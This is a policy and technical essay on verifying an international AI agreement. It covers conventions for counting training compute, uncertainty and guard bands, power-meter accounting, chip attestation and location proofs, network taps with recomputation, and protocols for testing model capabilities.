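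Training also continues after the main run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to favour attempts that scored well. Developers may also use synthetic data generated by other models. Suppose these two activities add 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the main run, and involve no recomputation. This is plausible, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, according to Erben and colleagues.

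| What the count includes | Without recomputation | With recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Main run, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 8.64 × 10²⁵ | 1.10 × 10²⁶ |

If a treaty set the limit at 10²⁶, the developer would exceed it under only one of these four counts.

### The choices a standard has to fix

Regulators and companies have already made some of these choices. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain how to estimate the total. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for such models (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). California's September 2025 law, SB 53, applies to models above 10²⁶ operations (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB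 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended its own counting rules in its *Issue Brief*.

A standard would first have to define what counts as one operation. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. The research organisation Epoch AI counts this as two operations, as chipmakers do when they state peak rates. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts it as one, which would reduce the example's total from 8.64 × 10²⁵ to 4.32 × 10²⁵.

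Chips can also store numbers at different precisions, and they typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission and the Forum both count every operation equally, whatever the format. Operations could instead be weighted by the effort they take. For an experimental format that stores each parameter in a single bit, Erben and colleagues use energy consumption to derive a factor of about 0.16 in place of 6, which would reduce the count for the main run in the example to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Equal counting prevents developers from lowering their count by changing format, but a verifier who uses the hardware formula still needs to know the format, because the peak rate depends on it.

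Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters might use 400 billion at a time. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, so this model would have the same total as the dense one in the example. Counting all the parameters would make the total five times as high. Inspectors would need some way to confirm the active share, which is a detail of the model's design.

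Developers also abandon many experiments and versions of a model. The Forum leaves discarded versions out of the count because they contribute nothing directly to the final model, and the Commission excludes experiments that only taught the developers something. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project used. Rivals negotiating a treaty have good reason to require that discarded runs at least be reported separately. Otherwise, a developer could describe a secret model as a failed experiment, and inspectors would have no record to compare with the chips' activity.

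In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, called the parent. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent toward the new model's total. Developers could therefore keep using a large model from before the treaty to give its abilities to new models with low compute counts. The exclusion would matter little if the same limit applied to the parent.

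Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. But if the data is publicly accessible, none of this compute counts, because the synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its compute total by publishing the data.

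Finally, a model's total can grow after its release. SB 53 counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning (further training, usually for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers can also combine finished models. If a developer combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into a single sparse model, the Commission's approach gives a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10²⁵ FLOP, though they acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

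The table compares the three sets of rules on the points that matter most for the example.

| | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Left out | No rule | Left out |
| Number formats | All equal | Integer and floating-point operations both count | All equal |
| Synthetic data | Counted unless public | No rule | No rule |
| Discarded experiments | Left out | No rule | Left out |
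| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | No explicit rule |
| Permitted inaccuracy | 30% of the reported estimate | No rule | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

Because SB 53 has no rule on recomputation, the imaginary model could fall on either side of California's existing limit. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. It must consider thresholds in international standards and whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. An international counting standard could therefore influence Californian law without a treaty.

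No formal standards body appears to have a project on how to count training compute. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no standardised method existed for different model designs and ways of training. The nearest ISO/IEC publication, *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (June 2026), helps developers compare training strategies by their efficiency. The projects that ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists for its subcommittee SC 42 include the robustness of neural networks, human oversight and functional safety. A 2026 document on the ITU's website defines "AI compute" for environmental purposes as the hardware and software resources that a model requires, which does not help anyone count operations.

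### Uncertainty and guard bands

Even after the parties agree on a convention, each count remains an estimate. Metrologists express the uncertainty of a measurement as a standard deviation, which they call the standard uncertainty. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within two standard uncertainties of the measured value about 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose a verifier applies the hardware formula with uncertainties of 3 per cent in the chips' total running time, 5 per cent in their peak rate and 8 per cent in their utilisation. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the compute estimate is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties, √(3² + 5² + 8²) ≈ 10 per cent.

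The example run, counted without recomputation, used an estimated 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two standard uncertainties amount to about 1.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true value could plausibly lie between 6.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The best estimate is almost 14 per cent below the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the measurement does not show that the run was legal, because the top of the range exceeds the limit.

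The usual remedy is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the highest value that inspectors accept. If the uncertainty were 10 per cent, inspectors could accept measured values up to 10²⁶ ÷ 1.2, or 8.3 × 10²⁵. The developer would have to make the run slightly smaller or pay for better measurement. If the uncertainty fell to 7.8 per cent, the same run would pass.

A margin can also protect the accused. German police deduct 3 km/h from a speed reading below 100 km/h before they fine a driver. If inspectors followed the same principle, they would report a violation only above 10²⁶ ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 × 10²⁶. A measurement between 8.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁶ could then prove neither compliance nor violation, and governments would have to decide in advance which of the two to presume.

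Standards bodies can supply much of the procedure. ISO/IEC 17025, which the OPCW's designated laboratories follow, already requires a laboratory to document how it accounted for uncertainty when it declares that a result is within a limit. The existing AI rules are less demanding. The Commission lets developers use any method they believe to be accurate within 30 per cent, partly because they may have to make the estimate before training ends. At that margin, a developer could in good faith report 8.64 × 10²⁵ for a run that used 1.12 × 10²⁶.

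The uncertainty calculation also assumes that errors are unintentional. A party that manipulates its equipment produces errors that all favour it, so a guard band must be combined with separate protection against tampering.

### Checking the total with meters

Current compute thresholds depend on developers' own reports, and *FLOP around and find out* argues that a treaty between rivals would need a technical way to estimate the operations in a training run. Compute accounting addresses the related question of whether a data centre did anything besides its declared work. Chips might eventually sign their own usage records, but Baker and colleagues also describe three ways to do the accounting with power meters and other sensors outside the chips. All three depend on separate checks that the declared work took place.

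Under the simplest method, the verifier measures how many hours the chips were active and calculates how many of those hours the declared work needed. In the example, 20,000 chips running for 104 days provide 50 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the main run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs all of them. If the verifier believes an efficient developer would reach 50 per cent, the run would need only 40 million, and the other 10 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

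A wrong assumption about utilisation can hurt either side. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent and an honest developer achieves less, the result is a false alarm. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the developer secretly achieves 50, the developer can hide 10 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the figure on the best utilisation that similar systems achieve in practice, and helping honest developers to reach it. That help would transfer technology to a rival, but they expect the efficiency gains to be limited and suggest that payment could compensate for them.

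A second option is to estimate the operations from electricity use. If P(t) is the power that the chips draw at time t, and E(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy under the conditions at that time, then:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

Suppose each chip in the example draws 700 watts. The 20,000 chips then use 35 gigawatt-hours over the whole run. At about 7.6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, this corresponds to 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the total with recomputation. A power meter's reading includes the energy used for repeated operations, but the Commission and the Forum exclude those operations from their counts. The verifier therefore has to explain a difference of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

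If the verifier accepts recomputation as the explanation for extra hardware operations, a developer who avoids recomputation could use those operations for secret training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could cap the ratio of hardware operations to unique ones. In the strictest case, the parties would prohibit recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient. A treaty standard should therefore require developers to report both totals, even if the limit applies to only one.

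The conversion from energy to operations is the least settled part. Operations per joule depend on the number format, data movement, the chip's speed and temperature, the cooling system and wear. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that its chips' output varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. In the example, a 10 per cent error in the conversion would change the count by almost 10²⁵ operations.

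The same power reading may also fit several kinds of work. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. Given its power use, the first could have performed either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the second either 200 of A or 100 of B. A cheat could declare 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, while performing 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. The verifier could reject declarations that assign work so inefficiently, but real data centres have far more possible combinations of servers and tasks.

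The remaining option is to check whether the recorded pattern of power use and data traffic over time matches the declared work, since training runs produce characteristic patterns. To learn what pattern to expect, the verifier could run the same work on similar chips in a secure facility, although hidden changes to those chips could spoil the comparison. A developer might also compress the declared work into fewer chip-hours while imitating its normal pattern. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to classify work from power use alone when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it, and somewhat more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the code.

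A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but the verifier must then subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip is more precise but may require changes to thousands of servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. For security, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, as in nuclear inspections. The owner could examine a random sample of them for unauthorised functions.

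Standards committees could already write rules for where to put meters, how to calibrate and seal them, and how often to record a reading. Converting those readings into a number of operations needs more research first. That research has begun on a very small scale. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano*, for example, covers a computer that fits in one hand.

### Compute as a weakening guide to capability

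This effort would be hard to justify if training compute were only weakly related to a model's capabilities. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), supported such thresholds, arguing that developers were making models more capable through ever larger training runs and that many of the new capabilities could also be used for harm, such as automated hacking.

The relationship between training compute and a model's abilities has become looser. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which existing rules often fail to count. Models can improve their answers by computing for longer during use, which no measure of training compute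 includes. Each year, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute.

Legal limits are slow to change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. They accept that some smaller models may be dangerous, but point out that the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities. The Forum's rules concern only compute, but it too would prefer thresholds based more directly on what models can do.

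A treaty could follow that preference and set its limits entirely by capability tests. It would still need compute accounting to rule out secret training of undeclared models, and the accounting is useful for this even if the number of operations poorly predicts a particular model's abilities.

Progress in algorithms weakens this reply but does not defeat it, because inspectors can tolerate less and less unexplained compute. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a certain dangerous ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The 10 million disputed chip-hours in the example would then be more than enough to train it.

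## Specifying how chips prove what they are and where they are

Compute accounting starts from a list of chips. If a developer declares 20,000 chips of a certain model in one building, the verifier needs to know that they are that model, since another could be twice as fast, and that none has moved to a building without meters. Inspectors could open the servers and read the labels, but not every day, and the labels do not show what software a chip is running. The computer industry has a partial substitute called remote attestation, in which a device sends signed evidence about its identity, software or location over a network for another party to check.

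### One exchange, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for attestation. The IETF published it in January 2023. It defines roles and messages and leaves the exact formats to other specifications.

Suppose an AI company rents a server abroad and will load its model there only if nobody has tampered with the machine. In the terms of the architecture, the server is the attester and the company is the relying party, because it relies on the result. A service that examines the evidence for the company is the verifier. The maker of the server's chips is the endorser, which vouches that they can produce honest evidence. The work begins in the factory:

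1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the certificate can check a signature, but only the chip can make one.
2. The manufacturer publishes reference values, such as the digital fingerprints of approved firmware (the software built into the hardware).
3. Each time the server starts, a small program in permanent memory takes the fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the operating system. If someone has altered a program, the server records the changed fingerprint before the program can interfere.
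4. The company sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
5. The server collects the fingerprints from its main processor and its AI chips, adds the nonce and signs the whole statement.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the nonce against the number sent, and the fingerprints against the reference values. If everything matches, the company releases the key that decrypts its model.

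Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record a good answer on Monday, install different software and replay the answer on Tuesday. But the nonce shows only that the chip signed the statement after receiving the number. The fingerprints in the statement may date from when the server last started, and the exchange doesn't show what the server did the month before.

The exchange also depends on the program in permanent memory and the signing key, for which the server itself cannot provide evidence. Birkholz and colleagues call such components roots of trust. If one of them is compromised, all later evidence may be false.

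Under an AI agreement, the state checking compliance would probably be both relying party and verifier, which the architecture allows, so it would receive the evidence itself. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server instead obtains a signed result from a verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. A data centre's owner would have good reason to prefer this model, because raw evidence lists firmware versions, which can help an attacker target machines running vulnerable ones. But a rival state would have just as much reason to reject a result from a verifier it did not choose. One solution would be a verifier inside the data centre that both sides have inspected and that releases only the result.

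### What industry is already standardising

Banks, cloud companies and phone makers want attestation for their own purposes, so much of the drafting is going ahead without a treaty. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists the attestation working group's documents and, in May 2026, showed the status given below. A proposed standard is the first level on the IETF's standards track. An individual draft is a text that anyone may submit and the group has not adopted.

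| Document | Purpose | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RATS Architecture | Roles and vocabulary | Published for information, 2023 |
| Entity Attestation Token | Format for signed claims about a device | Proposed standard, 2025 |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest | Format for endorsements and reference values | Working group draft, in final review by the group |
| EAT Attestation Results | Format for the verifier's conclusion | Working group draft |
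| Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers | Appraisal by more than one verifier | Working group draft |
| Geographic Attestation Results | Format for conclusions about location | Individual draft |
| Attestation of Hardware Components | Evidence from the parts of a machine | Individual draft |

Several other drafts on the list cover Intel and Arm technology, and one draft proposes a signed receipt for the answers of an AI model running in a protected environment.

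Evidence from individual components matters because an AI server's main processor, AI chips and network cards each run their own firmware, often from different companies. The industry association DMTF publishes a protocol, SPDM, that lets one component request another's certificate and firmware fingerprints, and Nvidia's data-centre chips support it. The Trusted Computing Group's DICE method derives a chip's keys from the firmware it loads, so altered firmware produces different keys. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in the Open Compute Project, where companies share hardware designs. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products. Rivals could examine an open design more easily than a secret one, but they would still have to check that the factory had followed it.

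### Tying a machine to a place

*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single signed statement showing both that a genuine chip is running approved software and where the machine is. Checking only one could miss a genuine chip in the wrong country, or altered software on a machine that reports the right location. The draft, known as V-PEA, dates from June, and its authors work at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle, the network company Aryaka and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Their motive is commercial and legal. India's central bank, for instance, has required since 2018 that companies store payment data only in India.

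V-PEA uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and signs records of the software a computer has loaded. The server first gathers a reading from a location sensor, such as a satellite receiver. It then computes a single fingerprint over these items:

- the TPM's public key
- a code that links the TPM to the particular sensor
- the fingerprint of the location data
- the fingerprint of the software that assembles the evidence
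- the nonce and the time
- a note of whether the location is in plain coordinates or hidden.

The TPM signs this fingerprint together with its record of the firmware and operating system. If someone combined the location from one machine with the software record of another, the signature would no longer match.

The owner can hide the exact coordinates with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The parties express the boundary of an approved zone as a set of arithmetic conditions. Software on the server then generates a proof that the secret coordinates meet those conditions. The verifier checks the proof and learns that the machine is inside the zone, but not where. If the conditions contain an error, the software could produce a mathematically valid proof for a machine outside the zone, so Krishnan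 and colleagues require an independent audit of the conditions.

They consider plain coordinates adequate for most data centres, whose addresses are rarely secret. Plain coordinates would also be adequate for declared commercial sites under an AI agreement. Hidden coordinates could be useful for a military computing centre that a government was willing to include in the count without revealing its location, though the other side would then be unable to visit it.

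V-PEA also includes an optional way to cover the time between checks. The verifier can derive each new nonce from the history of earlier statements:

new history = fingerprint(old history + fingerprint of the latest statement)

A server that skips a period cannot later insert a statement for it without changing every statement that follows. A gap shows the verifier which hours to ask about, but it is not evidence of cheating, because network failures can also cause gaps.

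The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a set of slides for a March 2026 meeting, proposed that the working group adopt an earlier version, but the June version was still an individual draft. It expires on 15 December 2026, and no newer version appears to have replaced it. Working demonstration software exists, but when it has neither a mobile network nor a satellite signal, it can take the location from a configuration file that anyone who administers the machine could edit.

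### Sensors, delays and borders

Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a TPM will sign whatever the sensor supplies, including a false position. Ordinary satellite signals carry no proof of origin, so someone with a radio transmitter can imitate them. The draft's highest level of trust therefore requires authenticated satellite signals, separate confirmation from a mobile network and a search for anomalies such as sudden jumps. The reasoning is that an attacker would find it hard to fake two independent channels at once.

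That reasoning is sound for a bank worried about criminals or a careless supplier. But a state that wants to deceive an inspector controls the building, the antenna and the country's mobile operators, so the channels are no longer independent. The draft warns that a government could coerce an operator into making false statements.

Response times are harder to fake, because no signal travels faster than light. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), a companion draft from March, gives one example of location evidence as the time a signal takes to travel between two machines, one of them at a known place. Light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre and 300 through air. If a chip answers a nearby computer within one millisecond, it is at most 150 kilometres away, whatever route the signal took. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying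 the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

A slow chip can make this measurement unreliable. A TPM may take a tenth of a second to produce a signature, long enough for a signal to travel to a machine 15,000 kilometres away and back. A usable method would need the chip to reply very quickly and send the signature later. The verifier would also have to control the computer that sends the challenge and place it fairly close to the chip. Even then, timing can detect a move to another country much more easily than a move to the building next door. It also doesn't help if someone has copied the chip's key to another device. V-PEA leaves methods of this kind, and the defences against relayed answers, to future documents.

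A visit may be the most reliable way to check where chips are in a declared data centre. Richardson's format has fields for the data centre, floor, room, cabinet and position in the rack, and allows a human auditor to sign them. The appendix that should describe the auditor's procedure contains only the word "Hello". An AI agreement would need that procedure more than a bank does, because inspectors could visit once, record which chip sits where, and use attestation between visits to check that the same chips still respond.

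Neither draft settles how to turn coordinates into a legal jurisdiction. Krishnan and colleagues ask who would maintain the map and under what authority, but leave the answer to later work. Richardson's format uses ISO's country codes, which give Taiwan its own code but name it as a province of China. Engineers could therefore bring a territorial dispute into a treaty by choosing a list of country codes. Governments could avoid much of the problem by agreeing on a list of sites with their coordinates and leaving countries out of the evidence.

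### When the manufacturer belongs to one side

In ordinary attestation, the verifier trusts the manufacturer, an arrangement Birkholz and colleagues treat as typical. This is reasonable in commerce, because a chipmaker that issued false certificates would lose its customers. In an agreement between rival states, however, the manufacturer may be subject to the government being inspected. If China checked an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, the US government could order Nvidia to certify chips with a hidden function, or to list altered firmware among the approved versions. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in a Chinese data centre.

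Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre pose the opposite problem. American inspectors might trust the certificates, but China would have to accept a foreign device that reports on Chinese computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American legislators had proposed that exported AI chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors but could hardly prove it, since no accepted method can show that a complex chip contains no hidden function. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, but some alterations are very difficult to see even under a microscope, and finding none in the sample would not prove that the other chips were unaltered.

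Birkholz and colleagues describe a way to rely less on the manufacturer, in which the verifier analyses a particular device and stores that device's own key. The verifier then trusts only machines it has examined. The owner, who has the machine for years, could still extract the key. Academic researchers with physical access to commercial security chips have repeatedly broken their protections, and a government has far more resources.

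Adding a second security chip from the other side to each server would do little by itself to solve this problem, because a TPM does not collect measurements. Other components send them to it, so a Chinese chip in an American server would sign whatever the American firmware reported. Using several verifiers, as one of the IETF drafts envisages, is similarly limited if they all examine evidence from the same root of trust.

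### How China and the United States came to share a security chip standard

Rival states have nevertheless agreed on a standard for such a chip, the TPM. Version 1.2 required RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for fingerprints, both developed in the United States. China had restricted foreign encryption since 1999, and in December 2007 it issued specifications for its own Trusted Computing Module. A leaked cable, US Embassy Beijing (2008), described this module as a domestic equivalent of the TPM and linked it to China's wish to rely less on foreign technology.

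ISO and IEC adopted TPM 1.2 in 2009 as ISO/IEC 11889. According to the foreword of ISO/IEC (2009), the Trusted Computing Group prepared the text, and it went through a procedure for specifications that outside organisations have already finished. The countries voting had little part in the design. According to some accounts, China opposed this version, which would fit its policy, but the foreword does not record how countries voted. It gives the approval threshold as 75 per cent of the national bodies casting a vote, so China could not have blocked the standard alone.

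Version 2.0 separated the chip's commands from its cryptography. A manufacturer can choose from a register of methods, which includes China's SM2 for signatures, SM3 for fingerprints and SM4 for encryption. The Trusted Computing Group held a summit with officials of China's information security standards committee, where one talk covered support for these methods in the ISO/IEC standard. The group had also run a forum for Chinese companies and academics since 2009. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted for the new version that year, including China, Russia and the United States. Huawei later took a seat on the group's board.

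The most detailed surviving objection came from DIN, the standards institute of Germany, an American ally. In its ballot comments, DIN (2014) repeatedly asked for the draft to be withdrawn. It complained that owners could not fully control or switch off the chip, that the fast procedure left no time to address national concerns, and that the Trusted Computing Group had ignored earlier criticism. It also feared that German government computers could come under "alien control". The standard passed, though Germany is not on the list of countries that voted in favour.

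DIN also criticised the flexibility that had accommodated China. Most commands in version 2.0 are optional and there is no minimum key length, so very different chips can all comply. A computer maker can tolerate this because it can specify the details in its purchase orders, but an inspector who learns only that a chip complies with ISO/IEC 11889 knows little about it. An AI agreement would have to add a profile, a document that states which commands, methods and key lengths are compulsory.

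The compromise allowed both countries to use the same commands and message formats while keeping their own cryptography and manufacturers. An American verifier can read a signed statement from a Chinese TPM and verify the signature, but the standard does not help the verifier decide whether to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Checking the work without trusting the chip

Some researchers have therefore stopped looking for a chip that both sides can trust. They want to record what enters and leaves the servers and to repeat samples of the work elsewhere. Baker and colleagues included network taps among their layers of verification, and later designs have worked out how two rivals could operate them together. In outline, the process runs as follows:

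1. A splitter in the optical cable copies the light that carries data into and out of a group of servers. It is a piece of glass without any electronics, so both sides can examine it thoroughly.
2. Recording devices, ideally one from each side, compute fingerprints of the traffic. Only the fingerprints leave the building, and the owner stores the data itself.
3. Later the verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random. The owner has to produce the matching data inside a sealed room at the site.
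4. Computers in the room repeat the declared calculation and compare the result with the recorded traffic. They release only an agreed answer, such as "match" or "no match".

The computers in the sealed room must also be trustworthy. A machine supplied by the verifier might leak business secrets, while one supplied by the owner might report false matches. Each side can instead bring its own machine and require the results to agree. One-way cables and shielding, which inspectors can check more easily than a processor, limit what either machine can send out.

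The verifier can check a small random sample of the fingerprints, because the owner does not know in advance which ones it will choose and so has to keep all of them genuine. Suppose the recorders produce one fingerprint per second for a rack of servers, about 9 million during a run of 104 days, and the verifier checks one in every 1,000. If the owner falsifies *k* fingerprints and a check always exposes a false one, the chance of escaping detection is 0.999ᵏ. That is 37 per cent for 1,000 false fingerprints and less than 1 per cent for 5,000, which cover 83 minutes of work on one rack.

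However, a check does not always give a clear answer. As with repeated training, rounding differences can keep an honest repetition from matching exactly. Loosening the tolerance for these differences reduces false accusations but leaves more room to hide data. A faulty memory chip can also cause a mismatch, so the parties need to agree on a series of further checks before anyone alleges a violation. A perfect match shows that the declared program ran, which helps only if somebody has established that the program is allowed.

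Taps also miss anything that stays inside a group of servers or happens in a building without taps. Guards, cameras or seals would have to protect the equipment, and power meters could help reveal undeclared work. However, the parties could add all of this to existing data centres, whereas a new security chip would take years to design and would not cover chips already in use. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the sealed room, but proving a large AI calculation still takes vastly more computing than the calculation itself.

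Pilot projects began to test these ideas in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two of them. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses DiFR, which compares a model's output with a reference run while allowing for small numerical differences. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.

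Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers in a research cluster with verification devices and invited others to attack them. A government-funded red team, a group that plays the adversary, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This arrangement is more informative for a future treaty, because the builders of a device are poorly placed to judge how well it resists a hostile state. Amodo has an interest in the field's success, and its article reports no results from either project. Results from racks may also not carry over to a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

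Amodo lists claims that such tools might check, for example that certain chips only answer users' requests and do no training, or that the model in use has passed particular tests. It asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one claim. A standards committee would also need to know which claims to prioritize before it could begin.

### What a standard could fix now

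Many of the messages in these systems would be the same whichever chip or tap proved reliable, so committees could define them while research continues on the harder parts.

| Interface | What a document could fix now | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a chip | Length of the nonce, who issues it, how soon the chip must answer | How to stop another device from answering |
| Identity and software | Serial number, chip model, firmware fingerprints, format of the signed statement | Whether the root of trust is honest |
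| Location | Coordinates with their accuracy, type of sensor, measured response time, record of the last visit | Whether the sensor received a genuine signal |
| Traffic records | Amount of data per fingerprint, numbering, clock accuracy | Where to place taps in the largest clusters |
| Recomputation | Format of the request, the stored data and the report | How large a numerical difference to accept |

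Existing IETF formats cover much of what is needed for identity and software, and the individual drafts are a start on location. No comparable formats or drafts exist for traffic records and recomputation, so the pilots would probably have to publish their own formats first.

Reference values need a procedure for updating them as well as a format. Every firmware update changes the fingerprints, and data centres install some updates urgently to close security holes. A verifier that had to approve each update beforehand could leave its rival exposed by delaying, but without any review, an update could introduce a function that falsifies the evidence. The parties might let the owner install updates immediately if it deposits a copy of each one for inspection within a fixed number of days.

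The formats must also allow the parties to replace the signature method. V-PEA's checking procedure accepts only RSA and ECDSA signatures. That excludes Chinese chips that sign with SM2, and a large quantum computer could break both permitted methods. NIST, the American standards agency, advises organisations to move to methods that resist the known quantum attacks. Its main standard for such signatures, ML-DSA, depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a better algorithm for solving them could weaken the signatures that depend on them.

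An agreement that named a single signature method could thus lose its evidence between negotiating rounds. Each signed statement could carry a label for its method and two signatures based on different mathematics, so that one remains if the other fails. Chips are harder to change than documents, because the key that checks the first program at start-up is often stored in memory that cannot be rewritten. Old records are also vulnerable, because once anyone can forge a signature, a statement dated 2027 might be a recent fake. The two sides could guard against this by exchanging digital fingerprints of their archives at regular intervals and signing the archives again with a new method before the old one fails.

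## Specifying how models are tested

If an agreement restricts models that could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, somebody has to test for those abilities, because even a complete and genuine record of which model ran on which chips does not show what the model can do. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must score below Y on a certain risk test. Such a rule works only if two laboratories testing the same model get about the same score, which requires an evaluation protocol that leaves little to their judgement.

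### What a protocol has to fix

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), by government testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union, describes much of what such a protocol would contain. The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China or Russia. The table combines the paper's main recommendations with details that laboratories in rival states would also need to settle.

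| Item | What the protocol should state | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, fingerprint of the weights, number format, company running it | One laboratory tests a compressed copy that performs worse |
| Tools and compute | Software, internet access, time and tokens allowed per task | A model with internet access looks up the answers |
| Prompts and elicitation | Exact wording, or the effort allowed for improving it | A clumsy prompt makes a capable model look weak |
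| Attempts | Number per task and how to combine the results | One laboratory reports the average, another the best of 20 |
| Scoring | Marking scheme, and who or what applies it | An automatic marker accepts answers that an expert would reject |
| Uncertainty | Number of tasks and method of calculating the margin of error | A chance difference looks like a real one |
| Reporting | Full logs, all settings, runs left out and why | Nobody can find out why two results disagree |

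Elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do, is the hardest of these to standardise. The network recommends identical scoring for every model but allows different prompts, because wording that suits one model may hide another's ability. Evaluators should refine their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from a separate set, because prompts tuned on the scored tasks may work only on those tasks. The guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final result, so a 200-task test would be scored on only 40 to 60 tasks.

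Rival states would also disagree about how much effort to put into testing a model. The inspected party benefits from a low score, so it has reason to prefer a brief test, while the verifier might want to spend months looking for a prompt that raises the score. A protocol could give each side's team equal working hours and compute, then use the higher of their two scores.

Evaluators often use another AI model to grade open-ended answers. The network advises checking the grading model's scores against human judgement on a representative sample. In a treaty, the two sides would also have to agree on the grading model, and each might distrust one made by the other's companies, which could change it without notice. They could instead choose a model with public weights and write a cryptographic hash of those weights into the protocol.

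### How the number of attempts can decide the verdict

Suppose a treaty forbids models that can solve more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and that a certain model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in *k* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved at least once | Under a 20% limit |
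|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Passes |
| 5 | 23% | Fails |
| 20 | 64% | Fails |

A second model might solve 5 per cent of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. It would match the first model's score after one attempt, but its score would still be 5 per cent after 20 attempts. An average from single attempts cannot distinguish the two models, so laboratories should report the results for each task separately.

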